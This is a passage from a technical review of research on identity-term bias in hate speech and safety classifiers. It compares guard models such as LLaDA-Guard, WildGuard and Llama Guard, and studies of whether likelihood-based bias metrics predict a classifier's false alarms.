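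LLaDA-Guard had an average F1 of 84.9 over six benchmarks, nearly the same as WildGuard, a verdict classifier, which had 84.8. LLaDA-Guard's confidence was more reliable. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, was 0.088, compared with 0.109 for WildGuard and 0.138 for the largest Qwen3Guard, another verdict classifier. Llama Guard 3 had the second-lowest error, at 0.095.

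| | Average F1 | Harmless prompts passed, PHTest (%) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 84.9 | 87.9 | 0.088 |
| WildGuard | 84.8 | 77.0 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 82.8 | 80.2 | 0.138 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 78.1 | 94.8 | 0.095 |

PHTest contains harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a mosquito. LLaDA-Guard flagged about one in eight of them, fewer than the other two strong classifiers but more than Llama Guard 3. It raised no false alarms on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing words typical of attempts to hijack a chatbot. Both results suggest that it relies less on single alarming words than some other classifiers do. Neither test varies the group mentioned, so the results don't establish whether this is also true for words like "gay" or "Muslim".

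One experiment is structured as a counterfactual test. Lek and colleagues took 250 safe responses and paired each with a safe request and then with an unsafe one. A model that judges responses should give the same verdict both times. With the unsafe request, the share of responses flagged rose by 6 percentage points for LLaDA-Guard, 31 for WildGuard and 42 for Qwen3Guard. Two models that use separate instructions for requests and responses showed almost no change, so a class-conditional design isn't the only way to keep verdicts stable when the request changes.

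Lek and colleagues also had LLaDA-Guard give verdicts directly by filling in a hidden label. Across five benchmarks, these verdicts had an average F1 of 0.79, compared with 0.83 for the likelihood comparison. (The paper prints 0.86 for the latter, but its individual results and reported difference both imply 0.83.) The same network therefore gives different answers depending on the method, as expected from the inconsistencies in masked models. This doesn't prove that comparing likelihoods is the better method, because the training penalties apply to the text and not to the label. A fair comparison would train a copy of LLaDA to give verdicts.

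LLaDA-Guard is a general safety model for English. Its benchmarks mix hate speech with violence, sexual content and other unsafe material, so its average scores are weak evidence of how well it detects hate speech.

### No identity-swap test so far

None of these studies changes only the identity term in a comment and compares the outputs, as Garg and colleagues do. No published study appears to have run such a test on any class-conditional classifier. The worst-group accuracy that Li and colleagues report cannot replace this test, because that measure compares different comments.

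The test would be simple. HateCheck's templates already supply symmetric pairs, and each pair needs four log-likelihoods, one for each combination of sentence and label. LLaDA-Guard would require extra care because it hides tokens at random. If it hides three tokens of a 20-token sentence in each of three rounds, there is a 61% chance that a given token is never hidden. Two runs on the same sentence can therefore differ in whether the identity term counts directly towards the score. A tester should hide the same positions in both sentences and use many more than three rounds, or part of the measured gap will be due to chance.

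## Whether likelihood tests predict a classifier's bias

For a class-conditional classifier, the likelihoods of two texts under each label exactly determine the gap between the classifier's outputs for them. Most hate speech classifiers don't work this way, so only experiments can show whether a language model that does badly on likelihood tests also makes a biased classifier. The answer matters to developers choosing a base model, because they can rarely turn every candidate into a classifier and test it.

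Researchers often group likelihood metrics, such as those of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, with embedding metrics as measures of "intrinsic bias". Embedding metrics compare the vectors a model uses to represent words, for example by checking whether "cooking" lies closer to "woman" than to "man". Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) distinguish the two in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* and note that critics have faulted both for failing to match a model's actual decisions. However, a finding that embedding metrics predict those decisions poorly is not evidence against likelihood tests, and a result about predicting occupations may not carry over to hate speech.

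### Toxicity classifiers

The most direct evidence comes from Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*. They applied one intrinsic and one extrinsic metric to 19 language models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. The intrinsic metric, which is based on likelihood, uses sentences such as "The [group] is ___" and measures how much naming the group raises the probability of pleasant or unpleasant words. They then fine-tuned each model into two classifiers, one on toxic comments published by Jigsaw (the developer of Perspective) and one on HateXplain.

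The study measured each classifier's false-positive rate on comments mentioning each group. A model counts as more biased if its scores have a higher variance across groups, and a classifier counts as more biased if its false-positive rates do. If likelihood tests predicted bias in false positives well, the correlation between these two variances across the models would be close to 1.

| Correlation across 19 models | Likelihood, Jigsaw | Likelihood, HateXplain | Embedding, Jigsaw | Embedding, HateXplain |
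|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.26 | 0.10 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Race | −0.37 | 0.73 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Religion | −0.37 | −0.38 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

With 19 models, a correlation must exceed about 0.46 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Only the correlation for race on HateXplain, at 0.73, does. The same likelihood scores correlate negatively with the results on Jigsaw's comments. The six correlations for the likelihood metric average almost exactly zero.

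This is weak evidence that no relationship exists, because it comes from only 19 models. The correlation of 0.26 for gender is compatible with a true correlation between −0.22 and 0.64, and the real uncertainty is larger because many of the models are different sizes of the same design. But a developer who picked the model with the most even likelihood scores could not have relied on getting a classifier whose false alarms were more even across groups.

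### Noisy and mismatched tests

One reply is that the two measurements concern different things. The likelihood metric is about pleasantness, while the classifiers detect toxicity. The groups also differ, since only the likelihood metric covers transgender people, Mormons and the Amish.

Cao and colleagues tested this by replacing the pleasant and unpleasant words in the embedding metric with 20 words typical of toxic comments and 20 typical of harmless ones. All six correlations with the classifiers rose, and the one for race on HateXplain went from −0.05 to 0.49. They report no similar fix for the likelihood metric.

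With the racial groups matched, the correlation between StereoSet's likelihood scores and stereotypes in the models' generated text rose from −0.18 to 0.08, which is still indistinguishable from zero. Mismatches between the two measures clearly matter, but removing this one didn't make the likelihood test useful.

Noise has a similar effect. If each measurement has a reliability of 0.5 (an illustrative value, where 1 means no noise), a true correlation of 0.8 shows up as 0.8 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.4. The faults in StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs probably cause some of this weakening, so a language model's bias could matter more for its classifiers than the published correlations suggest. Still, a developer has only the noisy score to go by, and that score predicts a classifier's bias poorly.

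### Occupations and other tasks

The other large comparison across models has no toxicity task. In *Debiasing isn't enough!*, Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022) studied 28 masked models, made up of seven originals and three versions of each that they had further trained to reduce gender bias. Their three likelihood metrics were StereoSet's, CrowS-Pairs' and AULA, a version of Kaneko and Bollegala's alternative that gives more weight to words that receive more of the model's attention.

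They compared these with gender bias in three tasks. In the occupation task, a classifier predicts people's jobs from their biographies, and bias is the difference between its accuracy for women and for men. In the similarity task, a model should rate "A nurse is walking" as equally similar to "A man is walking" and "A woman is walking". In the entailment task, a model should classify "The accountant ate a bagel" as neither implying nor contradicting "The man ate a bagel".

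The table gives Kendall's τ, which compares how two measures rank the models. A value of 0.53 means the measures agree on which model is more biased in about 76% of pairs of models, and zero means they agree in half. The first number in each cell uses the models' likelihood scores before fine-tuning on the task, and the second uses their scores afterwards.

| Task | StereoSet score | CrowS-Pairs score | AULA |
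|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | −0.02, 0.24 | −0.17, −0.17 | −0.20, 0.11 |
| Similarity | 0.53, 0.38 | −0.08, 0.12 | 0.24, 0.13 |
| Entailment | 0.22, 0.21 | 0.16, 0.05 | 0.30, 0.17 |

Only three of the 18 values are statistically significant: the two for StereoSet and the similarity task, and the 0.30 for AULA and entailment. Kaneko and colleagues conclude that nobody should use likelihood scores alone to decide whether to deploy a model. Part of the weakness may again come from a mismatch, since all three tasks are about gender, while StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs also cover race, religion and other attributes. The team doesn't report using only the pairs about gender.

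The kind of metric a study tests may affect its result. In a smaller comparison, *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned five models for the occupation task. CrowS-Pairs scores correlated only weakly with the gender gap in the fine-tuned models, while one embedding metric correlated strongly. But with five models, a correlation has to exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant, so neither result is strong evidence.

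Delobelle and colleagues nevertheless recommend avoiding most embedding metrics, because the results depend heavily on arbitrary choices. Templates that should carry no meaning, such as "This is the ___" and "The ___ is a person", sometimes gave scores that were almost uncorrelated or negatively correlated. The researchers suggest using likelihood metrics, perhaps alongside the embedding metric that did well, and always testing the finished application too.

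### What fine-tuning adds and removes

A likelihood test on the base model can't detect anything the classifier learns during fine-tuning. In Kaneko and colleagues' experiments, all three debiasing methods lowered bias scores on the likelihood tests, yet gender bias in the occupation and entailment tasks often increased. When the team checked two of the models after every 500 steps of fine-tuning, bias grew in both the debiased and original versions.

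They attribute this to the task data. In the entailment data, for example, masculine words are 2.5 times as common as feminine ones. The similarity task, where the treatment's effect mostly lasted, has the smallest dataset and the mildest imbalance. Three datasets are too few to show whether size or imbalance made the difference.

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) studied how fine-tuning affects toxicity classifiers. They worked mainly with one model, RoBERTa, and compared identity terms rather than models. They had RoBERTa complete sentences such as "The Muslim person is ___" and used a sentiment classifier to score how negative its 20 most probable words were. This measures the text a model produces and is not a likelihood metric, although the team reports similar results with a ranking-based alternative. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa on Dixon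 and colleagues' Wikipedia comments and measured false alarms for each of 50 terms.

The correlation across terms was 0.59, so the groups that RoBERTa described more negatively also tended to have more false alarms. This is a much better result than those across models. It may help a developer guess which groups a classifier will treat badly, but not which of several language models to choose.

Most of the correlation seems to have a common cause, because the same associations occur in the pre-training text and the labelled comments. Steed and colleagues used a regression to estimate the separate effects. A term's false-positive rate rose by 3.7% with an increase of one standard deviation in negative sentiment, and by 6.3% with a 10% increase in the share of the term's mentions that were toxic. In a parallel experiment on occupations, where they did use a likelihood metric, reducing the log-likelihood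 difference between "she" and "he" by 0.3 changed the ratio of correct predictions for women and men by only 0.5%.

Most of the interventions support the same conclusion. When the team fine-tuned a randomly initialised network instead of RoBERTa, its pattern of false alarms still correlated at 0.64 with the ordinary classifier's. The network had evidently learned many of the same biases from the labelled comments alone.

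But pre-training still matters. The team also removed every comment containing an identity term from the fine-tuning data. The random network's false alarms were then almost uncorrelated with the original pattern (0.09), while RoBERTa's hardly changed (0.93). RoBERTa labelled the single word "gay" as toxic, and the team suspects it learned this from how people use the word on the web. A developer can't remove such an association just by deleting the word from the labelled data.

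Steed and colleagues cite earlier evidence that an extra round of fine-tuning designed to reduce bias can make classifiers fairer in later tasks. In that case, the language model's earlier training does affect the classifier, even if a likelihood test can't measure how much.

### Larger models, fewer false alarms

*Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models* (Ali, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that the two kinds of measurement moved in opposite directions. The team pre-trained BERT in four sizes, from 11 million to 110 million parameters, on Wikipedia, general web text or both, then fine-tuned the 12 models to detect toxicity.

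| Measurement | Change as the models grew |
|---|---|
| Likelihood of "she" and "he" with occupations, Wikipedia | Slightly more biased |
| Likelihood of "she" and "he" with occupations, web text | Less biased |
| Likelihood of "she" and "he" with occupations, both | No consistent trend |
| Negative words about 50 identity groups | More negative |
| False-positive rate of the toxicity classifier | Lower, and more even across groups |

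The likelihood metric did not consistently predict the classifier's bias, and the measure of negative words predicted it in the wrong direction. Neither result is a strict test. The likelihood metric covers women and men at work, while the classifier test covers 50 groups in toxic and harmless sentences. The team also reports no correlation coefficient. Larger models are generally more accurate too, which lowers false-positive rates for every group.

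The terms "gay", "queer" and "homosexual" had unusually high false-positive rates at every model size. Ali and colleagues suspect that these terms appear too often in the toxic sentences used for fine-tuning. That explanation is doubtful, because they fine-tuned the models on template sentences. If every template appears with every term, "gay" is no more common in toxic sentences than "Christian", and pre-training is a more likely cause.

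All three toxicity studies focus on false alarms, so they do not show whether likelihood tests predict missed attacks. Missed attacks were the main remaining difference between groups in Wang and Song's 2026 audit.

### Why a small gap in loss proves little

The warning of Welbl and colleagues against trusting small differences in loss rests on a proof about a language model whose output passes through a filter. The argument has four steps:

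1. The model produces a text x with probability p(x). A classifier checks it, and the filter accepts the text with probability c(x). This is 1 if the classifier approves the text and a small number ε if it doesn't.
2. After a rejection, the model tries again until the filter accepts something. The probability of getting x from the whole system is q(x) = p(x) × c(x) ÷ Z, where Z is the average acceptance probability.
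3. Since c(x) is never below ε and Z is never above 1, q(x) is at least ε × p(x).
4. Taking negative logarithms and dividing by the number of tokens n gives

loss per token with the filter ≤ loss per token without it + (−ln ε) ÷ n.

Suppose that a tenth of a model's texts are about women and that the classifier rejects all of these and nothing else. With ε = 10⁻⁸, only about one accepted text in 900 million is about women. Yet the loss on a 500-token text about women rises by at most 18.4 ÷ 500, or 0.037 per token. Someone who looked only at the loss would probably see nothing wrong with a system that had practically stopped writing about women.

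| Length of text | Largest rise in loss per token, ε = 0.01 | Largest rise in loss per token, ε = 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 0.23 | 0.92 |
| 100 tokens | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| 500 tokens | 0.01 | 0.04 |

As Welbl and colleagues point out, the same could happen without an output filter. A new model trained to imitate the filtered system perfectly would have the same small rise in loss and the same bias.

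The effect on counterfactual tests depends on whether the tester averages the log-likelihood over tokens. Rejecting a text lowers its total log-likelihood by up to 4.6 for ε = 0.01 and up to 18.4 for ε = 10⁻⁸, regardless of its length, so the drop per token is small in a long text. In a pair of short sentences about a woman and a man, a difference of that size in the total would be obvious. The bound is therefore a strong objection to comparing average losses over long documents, but a weaker one to comparing the summed log-likelihoods of short pairs.

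The bound also concerns a classifier that filters a language model's output, not one built from the model.

### Likelihood and entailment on the same stereotypes

Many comparisons change both the stereotypes and the method of measurement, which makes disagreement hard to interpret. Felkner, Lim and May (2025) avoided this in *Textual Entailment and Token Probability as Bias Evaluation Metrics* by building two tests from the same list of stereotypes, which LGBTQ+ people had reported in a survey.

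The likelihood test works like CrowS-Pairs, with straight or cisgender people as the comparison groups. In the entailment test, the model receives "Sarah is pansexual" or "Sarah is straight" and classifies whether "Sarah lacks moral fiber" follows. The conclusion never follows, so the correct answer is always "neutral". The simplest version of the score is the percentage of cases in which the model assigns the conclusion a higher probability after the minority identity. The ideal score in both tests is 50.

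Felkner and colleagues applied the tests to nine models, each in its original form and after further training to reduce bias, using either news or tweets about the community. They fine-tuned every version for entailment before testing it. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Likelihood score: original, after tweets | Entailment score: original, after tweets |
|---|---|---|
| BERT Base Uncased | 74.5, 41.1 | 62.5, 51.4 |
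| GPT-2 XL | 66.2, 36.7 | 60.5, 48.3 |
| RoBERTa Base | 69.2, 54.3 | 73.5, 77.7 |
| BERT Large Cased | 70.7, 56.9 | 63.2, 70.7 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 55.8, 38.7 | 59.9, 72.4 |

The further training lowered the likelihood score in all 18 cases but raised the entailment score in eight of them, so anyone using only the likelihood test would have concluded that the training had worked every time.

The team tried eight ways of turning the entailment results into a score. Across the versions of BERT and RoBERTa, the best of these scores shared only about a third of its variance with the likelihood score (R² = 0.328). For the simplest scoring method, the R² calculated from the published scores is about 0.08.

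The entailment scores also mostly disagree with one another, so they can't be treated as the correct answer when judging the likelihood scores. Only five of the 28 pairs among the eight scores had an R² above 0.5. The choice between "straight", "cis" and "heterosexual" affected the likelihood results more, and the particular stereotype affected the entailment results more.

The likelihood test also responded more strongly to the further training, while the entailment test was better at finding the stereotypes that the training had missed, such as claims about drug use. Felkner and colleagues recommend combining both with a test of the finished application. For a hate speech classifier, that means a classifier-output test, because entailment is only a stand-in for classifying hate speech.

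### Older models and limited access

The correlation studies all used models that are small by today's standards. The largest in Cao and colleagues' comparison has 2.7 billion parameters, and the largest in Felkner and colleagues' has 1.6 billion. Wang and Song tested current models in 2026 but did not measure sentence likelihoods. The older correlations can't be assumed to hold for verdict classifiers, which may not have been fine-tuned on labelled hate speech.

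A direct test would require only one current model with public weights. A researcher could run it as a verdict classifier on HateCheck's templates and use the same network to compute the likelihood of every sentence. Comparing hundreds of sentence pairs would then show whether the pairs with large likelihood differences are the ones that receive different verdicts.

A likelihood test needs public weights because it uses the probability of every token in a text that the tester supplies, and many commercial providers withhold these probabilities. Some interfaces give probabilities only for the words a model writes, but the sentences in a counterfactual pair come from the tester. With such an interface, a tester can still get the probability of the answer "hateful", which allows a finer output test. Felkner and colleagues limited their study to models with public weights.

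A fine-tuned classifier is also harder to test because it produces scores for labels rather than words. The tester usually has to examine the language model the developer built it from, and a company may not disclose which model that was. Testing another public model would help little, since likelihood scores predict bias poorly even when researchers know the base model. A classifier-output test requires only submitting sentences and reading the results, so Röttger and colleagues were able to test two commercial products without knowing how they worked inside.
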